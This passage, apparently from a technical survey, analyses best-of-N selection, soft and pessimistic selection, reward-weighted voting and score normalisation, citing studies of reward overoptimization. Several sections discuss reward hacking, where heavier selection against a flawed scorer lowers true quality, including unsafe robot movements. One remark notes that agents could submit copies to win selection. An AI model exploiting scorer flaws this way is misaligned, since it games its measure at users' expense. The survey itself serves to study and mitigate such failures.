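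The formula is an empirical fit with no derivation, and Gao and colleagues could not find an equally simple rule for the amount of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supplies such a rule. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion, and drew up to 8,192 responses per prompt. As the number of training comparisons $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variance. Growth in line with $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two, but it rules out growth in proportion to $M$, which explained only 57.1%.

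Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit for a simplified model in which quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Since $K$ is about $\ln N - 1$ for best-of-N, the second term determines the limit once $N$ is a few times larger than $pM$, roughly the number of relevant comparisons. Beyond that point, more samples cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to tell the best outputs apart.

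### When true quality rises and then falls

Khalaf and colleagues, whose definition of reward hacking the first section gave, also analyse when it happens. They replace each score by its percentile $u$ among all the outputs the model could produce. The winner of N draws has a percentile with density $Nu^{N-1}$, so if $r(u)$ is the average true quality at percentile $u$, the expected quality under best-of-N is

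$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

As N grows, the density moves towards $u = 1$, and $f(N)$ depends increasingly on the quality of the top-scoring outputs. In the paper's worked example, quality is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, which peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at $u = 1$. If the best possible output has quality 1, a single sample averages 0.19. With best-of-N, average quality peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 samples, then drops to 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000.

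Their main theorem states that $f$ has at most one turning point for any bounded $r$, so quality can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The third pattern is reward hacking, which occurs when quality increases with the score at the bottom of the scale and decreases with it at the top.

The theorem is too general as stated, because it holds only if $r$ itself has no more than one turning point. Suppose outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles are right, outputs in the top 1% are right, and all others are wrong. Then best-of-N is right with probability $f(N) = 0.9^N - 0.5^N + 1 - 0.99^N$, which is 41% with one sample, 63% with three, 29% with 25 and 95% with 300. A designer who stopped increasing $N$ after seeing accuracy fall beyond three samples would miss the later rise.

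For every $r$, going from one sample to two changes the expected quality by twice the covariance between $r(u)$ and $u$, so picking the better-scoring of two outputs helps exactly when quality and score percentile are positively correlated. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, asked a model to write text in a particular user's style and measured quality by word overlap with what the user had written. They show that the gain from N samples is approximately proportional to $\rho\sqrt{\ln N}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality. On a task of writing titles for scholarly papers, $\rho$ was negative for 46% of the prompts, and best-of-N did no better than a random pick. An average over prompts can therefore obscure reward hacking that begins with the second sample on nearly half of them.

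Training a separate scorer for each user lowered that share to 37%, but on product reviews the separate scorers were almost useless for a quarter of the users. Zhang and He then trained scorers that predict a variance as well as a score, so that unpredictable examples count for less in training. With 30 samples, these scorers closed between 51% and 84% of the gap between random and perfect selection, depending on the task.

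### Softer selection

One way to limit overoptimization is to choose high-scoring outputs often instead of always taking the top one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) does this by picking output $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}}.$$

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) explains that $\beta = 0$ gives a uniformly random choice from the pool, and that the rule approaches best-of-N as $\beta$ goes to infinity. As N grows with $\beta$ fixed, the selected outputs approach a tilted distribution, in which each output's original probability is multiplied by $e^{\beta s}$ and then normalised. For scores between 0 and 1, the relative shortfall in expected reward shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. $\beta$ therefore limits how strongly the rule can favour high-scoring outputs, however many samples are drawn. In the example with one worthless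 output in 1,000, setting $\beta$ to 10 keeps the chance of returning a worthless output near 1% for any large pool, but the expected quality is 0.89, below best-of-N's peak of 0.94.

The tilted distribution has the highest expected score of any distribution with the same KL divergence, but soft best-of-N needs two settings, N and $\beta$, to approximate it. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which needs only one, $\mu$. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, samples that many outputs and returns the highest-scoring one. If scores are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence is at most 0.007 above that of the tilted distribution with the same expected score. Best-of-Poisson therefore raises the score efficiently, but if the score is a poor measure of quality, true quality can still rise and then fall, as it does under best-of-N.

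To find the peak, Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune. It takes a calibration set of outputs with known scores and known true quality, converts the scores to percentiles, and finds the setting at which the slope of expected quality is zero. For best-of-N it solves

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0.$$

HedgeTune needs true quality scores, either from human raters or from a better scorer that is too expensive to run on every request. It also has the same gap as the theorem: if expected quality has several turning points, the solution it finds may be a minor peak or a low point.

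Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, after reversing the relation between score and quality among the top-scoring summaries. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned $\beta$ had 10% higher expected quality than best-of-N from about 50 samples onwards. In a more realistic test, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels randomised, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, quality rose and then fell, and tuning any of the three methods avoided the fall. Other proxies disagreed with the gold model from the start, and for these the best $\beta$ was zero, which ignores the scorer.

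### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much any rule can achieve with a scorer whose root-mean-square error over the model's outputs is $\epsilon$. The answer depends on coverage, a number $C$ that measures how rarely the model produces good outputs. If a fraction $q$ of its outputs are good and the aim is to return one of those, $C$ is $1/q$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that the expected loss of best-of-N is at most

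$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\epsilon.$$

The first term accounts for the risk that the pool contains no good output, and it shrinks as N grows. The second accounts for the scorer's errors and grows with N. In the example with one worthless output in 1,000, $\epsilon$ is about 0.03, so the second term reaches 1, the whole range of quality, at 1,000 samples.

The best N balances the two terms, which leaves a loss of order $\epsilon^{2/3}$. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case no choice of N does better, although another rule can achieve a loss of order $\epsilon$. For an error of 0.001 and moderate coverage, the losses are roughly 0.01 and 0.001, respectively. Best-of-N falls short because the large N needed to find good outputs also increases exposure to the scorer's errors.

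Their alternative, Inference-Time Pessimism, gives the second job to a separate parameter $\beta$, where a larger value means more caution (the opposite of its role in soft best-of-N). The system first draws N outputs and finds the cutoff $\lambda$ at which the weights

$$w_i = \max\{0,\ (s_i - \lambda)/\beta\}$$

average 1. It then goes through the outputs in order, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. An output below the cutoff has no chance, and above it the chance rises in a straight line with the score. No output can become more than $(s_{\max}-\lambda)/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the model, where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. In the running example, a $\beta$ of 0.02 puts the cutoff at 0.80 and makes a worthless output ten times as likely as before, so it appears 1% of the time. The expected quality is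 0.92 for any large N, while best-of-N has fallen to 0.37 at 1,000 samples.

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules with 8,192 samples per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. On GSM8K, best-of-N with a weak scorer of 1.4 billion parameters reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's own, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With a scorer of 7 billion parameters, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%. The pessimistic rule therefore did better than best-of-N only with the weaker scorer. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison favours the pessimistic rule because Huang and colleagues tuned its $\beta$ but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suggest that the gap was small because these tasks count an answer as simply right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is close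 to optimal in that case.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N because it measures loss by win rate, which is how often one response beats another, regardless of margin. By that measure, best-of-N is optimal with the right N but still suffers from reward hacking when N is too large. The paper's simpler remedy is to return a random output from those that score above a cutoff. In the running example, a random choice from the top tenth has an expected quality of 0.94, which matches the peak of best-of-N and stays at that level as the pool grows. A designer still has to choose the size of the top group.

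Using several scorers is another option, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and notes that they require more compute.

### A test with robot arms

Most of these experiments use a second reward model as a substitute for the truth, but Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) could check the truth directly in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each step of a simulated task, such as placing an apple on a plate without touching a person's hand, the model proposed up to 75 short movements. A verifier simulated each proposal and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress, and the arm carried out the one with the highest score. Khattar and colleagues then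 introduced one of three errors into the verifier's simulation. They added random noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands.

The arm finished safely in 43.8% of attempts without selection, over all 60 task cases with ten attempts at each. Choosing from 75 proposals raised this to 49.8% with a perfect verifier and to 47.0% on average with a flawed one. The share of attempts with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 4.5% with the perfect verifier, but only to 9.1% with a flawed one.

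Some groups of tasks fared worse. On the hardest tasks near human hands, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% and violations rose from 10% to 18% as the number of proposals rose from 30 to 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out such groups after seeing the results, so these examples illustrate what can happen but aren't evidence of how often it does.

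The more informative result comes from a stricter rule, which discards every movement the verifier predicts to be unsafe and picks the one with the most progress from the rest. Under position noise, this rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with five proposals and in 161 with 75 proposals. With more proposals, the rule was more likely to find one whose danger the verifier had missed, and no filter based on the verifier's own predictions can remove such proposals.

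Khattar and colleagues found that soft best-of-N helped a little, but the best softness depended on the error. They divided scores by their typical spread and tried $\beta$ values of 0.5, 2, 8 and 16, with 75 proposals each time.

| Error in the verifier | Safe completion, best-of-N | Safe completion, soft best-of-N | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 2 |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 16 |
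| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 8 |

The winners' scores may explain this result. Under position noise, the chosen movement had an average predicted score of 0.190 and an average true score of 0.020, so nearly nine tenths of the predicted score was error. Under the other two kinds of error, less than a fifth was. The rule should therefore be softer when more of the predicted score is error. At a $\beta$ of 16, a movement that scores one standard deviation higher is about nine million times as likely to win, so the choice is random only among near-ties. The gains are uncertain, since each percentage has a margin of error of about three points either way.

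Khattar and colleagues also tried to recalibrate the balance between safety and progress. Recalibration raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 on the tasks near human hands. But across all the tasks, it made results worse when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and under position noise the fitted weight on safety was zero.

### Best-of-N and the axioms

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it satisfies all three versions of scale invariance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every output correctly is optimal for best-of-N. The same scorer can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

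Scale invariance does not protect against a bias towards one kind of output, because such a bias changes the order of the outputs. Suppose a scorer adds 0.25 to long outputs. In the six-output pool from the first section, if B's output that scored 0.7 is long and C's output that scored 0.9 is short, the bonus raises B's score to 0.95 and B wins.

Best-of-N also satisfies independence of clones, but only for exact copies with equal scores. An output gains more from near-duplicates when the scorer's errors on them are more independent. Suppose one output is better than a rival by 1.5σ, where σ is again the standard deviation of the scorer's error. It beats a single version of the rival 86% of the time, but it beats 20 paraphrases with independent errors only 37% of the time. This is the worst case, since a scorer that overrates one paraphrase will usually overrate the others too. If the errors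 on any two paraphrases have a correlation of 0.9, the highest of the 20 errors averages 0.59σ, compared with 1.87σ when the errors are independent. A later section covers discounting near-duplicates, which addresses this problem.

Best-of-N fails scaling monotonicity, as the first section noted, and a version of the failure persists when a system is allowed to submit several answers. Huang and colleagues describe their pessimistic rule as scaling-monotonic because, for a fixed $\beta$, its guarantee holds however large N becomes. This condition is weaker than the first section's definition, which requires the loss to approach zero as the scorer improves. In the running example, with a $\beta$ of 0.02, the loss would still be 0.07 even with a perfect scorer and unlimited samples. To meet the stricter condition, a designer must lower $\beta$ as the scorer improves.

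Soft best-of-N loses some of the hard rule's invariance. Adding a constant to every score has no effect, because the constant cancels, but multiplying every score by ten is equivalent to multiplying $\beta$ by ten. In the six-output pool with $\beta = 5$, soft best-of-N returns C with probability 58%, B with 34% and A with 8%. Multiplying the scores by ten raises C's probability above 99.9%. Dividing the scores by their spread within the pool restores invariance to multiplication, but not to other changes that preserve order. The random choice from the top tenth uses only the order of the scores, so it is invariant to every change that preserves order.

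Soft selection also violates independence of clones, because $k$ copies of an output get $k$ times the weight of one. Adding three copies of B's better output to the pool lowers C's probability from 58% to 35%, although C still has the highest score. This effect is intended when the copies are sampled from the model, because an output's frequency in the pool estimates its probability under the model, which the tilted distribution multiplies by $e^{\beta s}$. But if several agents submit outputs, one of them can submit copies on purpose to raise its chance of winning without writing anything better.

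## Adding up scores, and replacing scores with ranks

Reward-weighted voting, which returns the answer with the highest total score, uses both agreement and quality. It requires more of the scorer than best-of-N does, because a sum depends on the scale's zero point and the size of the differences between scores, as well as their order. Replacing the scores with ranks removes the dependence on the scale, but makes the result depend on which other outputs are in the pool.

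### The zero of the scale

Suppose answer A has three outputs that score 0.3 each, and answer B has one output that scores 1.0. B wins by 1.0 to 0.9. If the scorer adds 1 to every score, A wins by 3.9 to 2.0. Adding a constant $c$ raises each answer's total by $c$ times the number of its outputs, so a positive constant favours answers with more outputs. Here, any constant above 0.05 makes A win. With a very large constant, the rule becomes majority voting, and the scores only break ties.

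A larger pool does not help. Nguyen and colleagues show that as N grows, reward-weighted voting almost always returns the answer with the largest $p_k\mu_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives answer $k$ and $\mu_k$ is the average score of outputs with that answer. (They assume normally distributed scores, but the limit is the same for any scores with a finite average, by the law of large numbers.) Suppose the right answer has a probability of 35% and an average score of 0.7, and a wrong answer has 45% and 0.4. The right answer wins by 0.245 to 0.18, although majority voting would return the wrong one. But adding any constant above 0.65 to every score makes the wrong answer win, and more samples make that outcome more certain.

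Negative scores also cause a problem, because an extra output for an answer can make that answer lose. If answer A has one output with a score of 0.2 and answer B has one with a score of 0.5, B wins. A second output for B with a score of −0.4 lowers B's total to 0.1, and A wins. Reward-weighted voting therefore satisfies support monotonicity only if no score is negative. If every score is far below zero, the answer with the fewest outputs wins.

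The zero of a reward model trained on comparisons is arbitrary, as the first section explained, and *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the unit often is too. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that, with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible model, the standard training method learns rewards that rank responses by how often they beat a random response from the comparison set (their Borda scores). Such a reward measures a response's standing among other responses, and there is no reason three responses with a reward of 0.3 should together be worth 0.9.

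Di and colleagues prove that even with a meaningful scale and an exact reward model, weighted voting can keep losing a fixed amount of quality, however many samples it has. For example, if an excellent answer with quality 1 makes up 20% of the samples and a mediocre one with quality 0.5 makes up 60%, the mediocre answer wins by 0.3 to 0.2. Reward-weighted voting therefore fails scaling monotonicity, as majority voting and best-of-N do. It also violates independence of clones, because each extra copy with a positive score adds to its answer's total, so twenty copies scoring 0.06 each would beat B's single output at 1.0.

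### Exponential weights

If we replace each score $s$ with $e^s$ before adding, shifting all the scores no longer affects the winner, but rescaling them still can, for the same reason as in soft best-of-N. In the pool above, A now wins by 4.05 to 2.72, and it still wins if the scorer adds 1 to every score. But doubling the scores gives A 5.47 and B 7.39, so B wins. The winner changes when the multiplier passes 1.57. The multiplier acts like $\beta$ in soft best-of-N, except that values near zero give majority voting instead of a random choice.

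No other function that uses the scores avoids both problems. Suppose the rule gives each output a positive weight $w(s)$ that depends only on its own score and does not fall as the score rises. An answer with $m$ outputs at score $s$ beats one with $n$ outputs at score $t$ when $m\,w(s) > n\,w(t)$. If adding the same amount to every score can never change the result, then $w(s)/w(t)$ must depend only on $s - t$, which is true only of exponential functions. By the same reasoning, multiplying positive scores by a positive constant can never change the result only if $w$ is a power of $s$. The only function in both families is a constant, which gives majority voting. An additive rule with positive weights that uses scores and is unaffected by either change must therefore make an output's weight depend on the rest of the pool.

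### The optimal weights

If the scores are real probabilities, their zero and unit are not arbitrary, and probability theory then determines the best weights. The section on majority voting gave the result of Ai and colleagues for voters of equal accuracy. Their general theorem covers voters of different accuracy. If voter $i$ picks the correct one of $K$ options with probability $x_i$, and the voters' errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, then the most accurate rule gives that voter the weight

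$$w_i = \ln\frac{x_i(K-1)}{1-x_i}$$

and returns the option with the highest total. The fraction is the factor by which one vote multiplies the odds of its option against any other. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their logarithms add.

| Accuracy of the voter | Weight with 2 options | Weight with 4 options | Weight with 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.10 | 0 |
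| 25% | −1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.50 | 2.60 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 4.39 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.69 | 6.79 |

A voter who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one who does worse than random gets a negative weight. Agreement counts for more relative to accuracy when there are more options, because independent voters are then less likely to agree on the same wrong one. A voter with 90% accuracy outweighs five voters with 60% accuracy when there are two options, but only two such voters when there are four options.

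Ai and colleagues simulated four voters with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. On two-option questions, majority voting was right 85.1% of the time, the best voter 90.3% and the optimal rule 91.4%. The optimal rule's weights let the other three voters overrule the best one only when all three vote against it, so the rule gains little over the best voter alone. On 10-option questions, majority voting reached 95.5% and the optimal rule 96.8%.

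Ai and colleagues also combined GPT-4o with three smaller models, estimating each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement between them, without using the correct answers. On MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, the weighted vote scored 90.4%, compared with 89.3% for majority voting and 91.0% for the best single model. Under the theorem's assumptions, the optimal rule can't do worse than its best voter, so either the models' errors were correlated or the estimated accuracies were wrong. On the questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, the weights raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%.

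### From voters to scored outputs

When all the outputs come from one model, they have the same accuracy before anyone scores them, and the score is what distinguishes them. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best weight for an output with score $s$:

$$w(s) = \ln\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} + \ln\frac{q(K-1)}{1-q}.$$

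$f_1$ and $f_0$ are the distributions of scores among right and wrong outputs, and $q$ is the generator's probability of giving the right answer. The first term measures what the score adds, and the second is the weight of an unscored vote. If $x$ is the probability that an output with score $s$ is right, then by Bayes' rule $\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{x}{1-x}$. Substituting this gives the formula of Ai and colleagues again, with $x$ as the output's probability of being right instead of a voter's long-run accuracy.

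The formula therefore needs calibrated scores, and every form of scale invariance discards the information that calibration supplies. Suppose there are four options, A has three outputs that are each right with probability 0.3, and B has one that is right with probability 0.45. The weights are 0.25 for each of A's outputs and 0.90 for B's, so B is the better choice by 0.90 to 0.75. If all the probabilities double, the weights are 1.50 and 3.30, and A is the better choice by 4.51 to 3.30. The better choice changes because an output with probability 0.3 is only slightly better than a random guess among four options, while three outputs at 0.6 together outweigh one at 0.9. A rule that gives the same winner whenever the scores are doubled must therefore choose the less probable answer in one of these two cases.

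Optimal weights also violate support monotonicity. With four options, an output that has a 10% chance of being right has a weight of −1.10, so it counts against the answer it supports. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026), which studies log-odds weights for human voters, describes the result as signed evidence aggregation rather than a weighted majority. Negative weights make sense if the outputs are honest samples, because an output that is probably wrong makes every other answer more likely. But they are dangerous if someone can add outputs on purpose, since twenty deliberately bad arguments for the right answer would subtract 22 from its total if the scorer gave each a 10% chance of being right.

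### Measured gains from calibration

Kuang and colleagues tested calibrated weights with five generators and seven process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They fitted the weights on about 1,000 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested them on other questions. One method subtracts a constant $b$ from every score before adding the scores up. The other converts each score to log-odds before subtracting a constant. The table gives the accuracy of each rule with 32 samples per question, averaged over the five generators.

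| Scorer | Majority voting | Best-of-N | Sum of raw scores | Sum after subtracting a constant | Sum of adjusted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 61.9% | 62.6% |

Subtracting a constant changes only the zero of the scale, so its column shows how much the shift problem affects accuracy. With the Llama scorer, subtracting a constant raised accuracy by 2.5 points, and converting to log-odds added only another 0.7. The best constant was positive for every generator, so low-scoring outputs counted against their answers. With the first scorer, calibration made almost no difference because that scorer had little to add to the vote.

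The average gain also varied by generator. With the Llama scorer, log-odds weights improved on raw scores by 5.9 points for each of the two DeepSeek generators, but by only 0.7 to 1.7 points for the other three. A designer therefore cannot assume that weights fitted to one pair of models will suit another. Applying weights to a new subject seems less harmful. When Kuang and colleagues fitted weights on one subject of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and tested them on the other subjects, average accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 57.6% for raw scores.

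The closest approximation to the theoretical formula did worse than the simpler adjusted log-odds. When Kuang and colleagues estimated $f_1$, $f_0$ and $q$ separately, the formula reached 60.2% with the Llama scorer, against 62.6% for adjusted log-odds. For most scorers, their estimate of $q$ for a given question was wrong by more than 0.2 on average. When they used the correct answers to estimate these quantities, the same formula reached 65.3%, so much of the remaining loss comes from not knowing how hard each question is.

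A weight based on average accuracy can even have the wrong sign. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (Shu, 2026) studied panels of seven samples and replaced one sample's vote with a verifier's verdict. This can change the result only when one vote decides the question. On a set of coding tasks, the verifier was right 87% of the time overall but only 36% of the time on these close votes. For a yes-or-no verdict, 87% accuracy implies a weight of 1.90, and 36% implies a weight of about −0.6. The 36% figure comes from just 14 close votes on nine tasks, so its size is very uncertain. But close votes are where a weight matters, and they are likely to come from questions that are also hard for the verifier.

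A total score is also a poor measure of confidence when the number of outputs varies. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) analyses systems that read several documents and accept a label once its summed weight passes a threshold. Suppose a reader reports the label for 90% of documents when it is true and 20% when it is false, and the label is true in 20% of cases. Two reports from three documents give a probability of 39%, but two reports from six documents give 0.1%, because the four documents without a report are evidence against the label. The sum is the same in both cases, so the threshold treats them alike. A system that uses a total to decide when to stop sampling or decline to answer would make the same mistake.

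### Normalising within the pool

Fitting calibrated weights requires labelled questions. Without them, a designer can try to remove the arbitrary zero and unit by comparing each score with the others in the pool. Min-max normalisation replaces $s$ with

$$\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}},$$

so the worst output gets 0 and the best gets 1. A z-score subtracts the pool's average and divides by its standard deviation. Adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by a positive number leaves both kinds of normalised score unchanged.

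With min-max normalisation, A's three outputs at 0.3 all become 0 and B's output at 1.0 stays at 1, so B wins. If we add a terrible output that scores −1 and supports a third answer, C, then A's outputs become 0.65 each and A wins by 1.95 to 1. The new output gives no evidence about whether A or B is right, and C has no chance of winning. If the new output supports B instead, its normalised score is 0 and A still wins by 1.95 to 1, so B loses because of the extra support.

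Min-max normalisation can violate score monotonicity, which raw sums satisfy. Suppose B has four outputs with scores of 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and A has one with a score of 0.8. After normalisation, B wins by 1.125 to 1. If B's worst output improves from 0 to 0.2, the minimum score rises to 0.2, which lowers the normalised scores of B's other three outputs. B's total drops to 0.5, and A wins.

A single extreme score can also determine how the rule behaves. One output at −1,000 pushes all the others close to 1, which turns the sum into a majority vote. One output at +1,000 pushes all the others close to 0 and wins on its own, so an output can win by exploiting a flaw in an unbounded scorer.

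A less obvious defect of z-scores is that agreement helps answers that score above the pool's average but hurts those that score below it. This happens because an answer's total is the number of outputs that give it, multiplied by the difference between their average score and the pool's average, and divided by the pool's standard deviation. If there are only two answers, one is above the pool's average and the other below, so the answer with the higher average wins however many outputs support each. For example, ninety outputs that score 0.80 would lose to a single output that scores 0.81.

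Some methods normalise at the level of answers instead. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) min-max normalises each answer's average score and frequency across the answers in the pool, then adds the two with equal weight. It reports that this improves on both majority voting and selection by the reward model. But when only two answers appear, each normalised quantity is 1 for one answer and 0 for the other. If one answer is more frequent and the other has the higher average score, they tie, whether the vote is 3 to 1 or 31 to 1. In the pool with A's three outputs at 0.3 and B's one at 1.0, adding an output for C with a score of 0 breaks the tie in favour of A, by 0.65 to 0.5.

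Normalisation within a group is also common in training. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) standardises a coding agent's scores within groups of attempts at the same task, so that the reward depends on how well an attempt scored relative to its group. A relative measure suits training there because the aim is to make the model better than its own recent attempts. It is not enough for a system that has to return the right answer, because an above-average attempt can still be wrong.

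### Several scorers on different scales

Normalisation is harder to avoid when a system adds up scores from several scorers. If one scorer reports numbers between 0 and 1 and another between 0 and 5, the second will dominate a raw sum. Before combining reward models with different scales and offsets, Zou and colleagues convert each model's scores to z-scores over all the candidates for a prompt.

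Here too, an output that cannot win can determine which other output wins. In the table below, two scorers rate outputs X and Y the same way in both pools, and only the third output differs.

| Pool | Output | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Sum after min-max normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | 0.8 | 4 | **1.80** |
| First | Y | 0.6 | 5 | 1.33 |
| First | Third output | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | X | 0.8 | 4 | 1.50 |
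| Second | Y | 0.6 | 5 | **1.75** |
| Second | Third output | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the first pool, the third output stretches the range of scorer 2, which shrinks Y's normalised lead on that scorer. In the second pool, the third output stretches the range of scorer 1 instead, which shrinks X's lead. Z-scores give the same two winners. If the scorers are the voters and the outputs are the candidates, this dependence on the third output violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Normalisation is harmless in best-of-N with a single scorer, because it preserves the order of the scores. The problem arises when the system adds normalised scores across outputs or scorers.

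One solution is to normalise against a fixed reference set instead of the pool. The designer scores a standing collection of outputs once and uses its average and spread for every prompt. If the scorer's scale changes, the reference scores change with it, so shifts and rescalings still cancel, and no output in the pool can affect another's weight. The drawback is that a score that is high for a hard prompt may be low for an easy one. Using a separate batch of samples for the same prompt as the reference set would solve that problem too, but would take more computation.

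### Weights from ranks

Ranks go further than normalisation, since they are immune to every change that preserves the order of the scores. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed rank weights because summed scores are sensitive to scaling. They order the N outputs by confidence and give the output at rank $r$ a weight of

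$$(N - r + 1)^p.$$

With $p = 1$ and four outputs, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. These resemble the points of a Borda count, but they come from one ranking of outputs instead of many voters' ballots. Setting $p$ to 0 gives majority voting, and a very large $p$ gives best-of-N.

Their scorer, self-certainty, needs no second model. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Self-certainty uses the KL divergence to measure how far these probabilities are from equal, then averages over the output. Most other confidence measures in their comparison favoured longer outputs, but self-certainty hardly depended on length.

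Kang and colleagues compared several ways of combining these scores on MATH, using the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Rule | Accuracy with 8 samples | Accuracy with 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 58.60% | 63.40% |
| Highest average score | 46.92% | 32.94% |
| Sum of scores | 59.06% | 63.51% |
| Rank weights, $p = 0.5$ | 59.08% | 63.71% |
| Rank weights, $p = 1.2$ | 58.86% | 64.10% |

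Averaging the scores clearly works badly, and it gets worse with more samples. A larger pool contains more answers that only one output gives, and the highest of many single scores usually exceeds the average of a large group. Using z-scores gives the same result as averaging whenever there are two answers. The other differences are small. With 64 samples, the best rank weights beat the sum of scores by 0.6 points and majority voting by 0.7.

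On average across four benchmarks in mathematics and code reasoning, rank weights with $p = 1.2$ scored 56.5%, majority voting 56.2%, and best-of-N with self-certainty 52.7%. Kang and colleagues also had to adjust $p$ to the size of the pool. On MATH, the best value rose from 0.5 with 8 samples to 1.2 with 64, and they suggest 0.3 for pools of up to 16 outputs and 1.2 for pools of 32 or more. Because they report results for several values of $p$ on the test problems, the best score slightly overstates what a designer would get by fixing $p$ in advance. Althoubi's comparison, which found no significant gain from any confidence-weighted vote, is another reason for caution.

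### Ranks for images and text

Usman, Ayub and colleagues (2026), in *VisConf*, apply the idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their score multiplies two quantities. The first is self-certainty, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 using the 5th and 95th percentiles of the values in the pool, so that a few extreme values cannot stretch the scale. The second is the share of the model's attention that goes to the image instead of the text. They then give the output at rank $r$ a weight of

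$$\frac{N-r}{N-1},$$

which is 1 for the top output and 0 for the bottom one, with no exponent to choose.

They drew 32 outputs per question from three small models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma4-E2B) on the 4,230 questions in MathVista, MMMU-Pro and MMStar. They compared the rules on pools of 8, 16 and 32 outputs, and the table gives averages over all models, benchmarks and pool sizes.

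| Rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random output | 50.80% |
| Best-of-N with the VisConf score | 53.78% |
| Majority voting | 55.38% |
| Self-certainty with $(N-r+1)^{1.2}$ | 55.74% |
| VisConf score with $(N-r)/(N-1)$ | **56.36%** |

The gain over majority voting is 0.98 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.18, so it is small but probably real. Most of the gain comes from combining the score with agreement, and little from using ranks. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, adding up the raw VisConf scores gave 55.02%, and replacing them with ranks gave 55.23%. Kang and colleagues' weights, applied to the same scores, gave 54.93% to 55.21%, depending on $p$.

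The VisConf score only weakly separates right outputs from wrong ones. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave both right and wrong outputs to a question, a right output had a higher score than a wrong one only 55% of the time. Such a score can decide a close vote, but it is too unreliable to overturn a clear one. On questions where fewer than half of the 32 outputs from InternVL3-8B were right, the weighted vote corrected 110 of majority voting's errors and introduced 29 new ones. Where at least half were right, it corrected none and introduced 24. Overall, the weighted vote got 57 more questions right than majority voting.

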